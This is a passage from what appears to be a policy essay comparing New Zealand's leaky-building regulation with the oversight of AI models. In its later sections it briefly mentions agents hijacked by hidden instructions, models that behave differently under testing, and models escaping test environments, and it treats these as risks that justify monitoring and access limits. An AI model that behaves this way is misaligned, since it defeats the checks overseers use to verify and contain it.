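Layton proposes reducing false reassurance by certifying less. New Zealand's compulsory vehicle inspection covers safety, noise and emissions, and people don't take it as a guarantee that the gearbox is sound. He suggests that building officials should likewise check only for dangers that affect people other than the owner, and leave other aspects of quality to warranties, reputation and private surveyors.

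The inquiry took the opposite view of houses, which it regarded as too important to leave to market forces. Its evidence about failed builders and expensive lawsuits makes Layton's proposal risky for home buyers, but the proposal fits AI better. Under his test, an official would check whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon, because the victims would be people who had never bought the chatbot. The official would not certify that it writes good letters.

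### Freedom that grows with the checks

A government could also allow a new kind of design only where officials can check it. Golden's county did roughly this when it stopped accepting synthetic stucco because its inspectors could not verify it. Builders could still use other claddings. Mumford similarly thinks that if regulators cannot manage the risk of a large technological step, they may have to return to small steps and trial and error in high-risk areas.

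For AI, this would mean tying each new permission to a test that already exists. A developer could give an agent access to customers' email once testers had measured how well it resisted hidden instructions, but could not let it run a power grid until someone could test the consequences of its mistakes. The developer could still choose how to build the agent.

The main danger of this approach is that it could freeze current practice. Established firms have tests that suit their products, while a newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar design may wait years for a suitable test. Officials may also grant freedom wherever they have a convenient measurement, even if it predicts little. A regulator could reduce both problems by paying for new tests itself and by letting a developer propose a test, which outsiders would then try to defeat.

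A milder version is qualified approval, in which officials rate each product by how much evidence supports it. Zuccollo and Hensen think this suits simple products with short lives, but that house buyers would struggle to interpret the ratings. They also expect owners to demand compensation if a highly rated design failed. For houses they prefer a government insurance scheme. Such a scheme would have helped New Zealand's owners pay for repairs, but it could not help after a disaster too large to repair.

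### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so they are easier to check than New Zealand's thousands of builders were. An office with 10,000 hours a year could spend 500 hours on each of 20 AI models, whereas the short-staffed council in the queue model had 10 hours per design. Large developers are also less likely than small builders to shut down before a claim arrives.

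But having so few AI companies makes it harder for a regulator to be independent, because the regulator, like a private auditor, would depend on the same few firms. Those firms can also afford to lobby. New Zealand could learn from builders whose houses stayed dry, whereas the leading AI developers use such similar methods that they may all make the same mistake.

When a developer releases one model to millions of people, a single careful check covers every user, and a single patch often can too, but any defect the checkers miss also reaches every user. Builders took years to repeat a bad wall tens of thousands of times, which gave the BIA time to respond. An AI developer can reach that many users on the first day, so checks before release matter more for AI than they did for houses.

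An AI model might also behave differently when it is being tested, which a wall cannot do. This is a strong argument against outcome-based rules that rely only on tests before approval. It strengthens the case for monitoring models in ordinary use, examining how they work internally, and limiting what they can do if the tests turn out to be wrong. Prescriptive limits on a model's access have an advantage here, because a model without a network connection cannot use one, however it behaves in a test.

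New Zealand also survived its failure. Owners lost money and some became ill, but the government could count the affected houses, change the rules and pay for some of the repairs. If an AI system helped cause a pandemic, or acted beyond anyone's control, there might be no comparable chance to correct the rule. That weakens the case for liability and for monitoring that leads to action only after serious harm, and strengthens the case for approval before release.

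It also makes good prescriptive rules harder to write, since most such rules are based on earlier failures. Downing could tell builders not to put stucco under a roof without eaves because people had tried it and seen the walls get wet. AI regulators cannot wait for that kind of evidence about the worst risks. They will have to learn from near misses, such as the models that escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026, and collect the details while the harm is still small.
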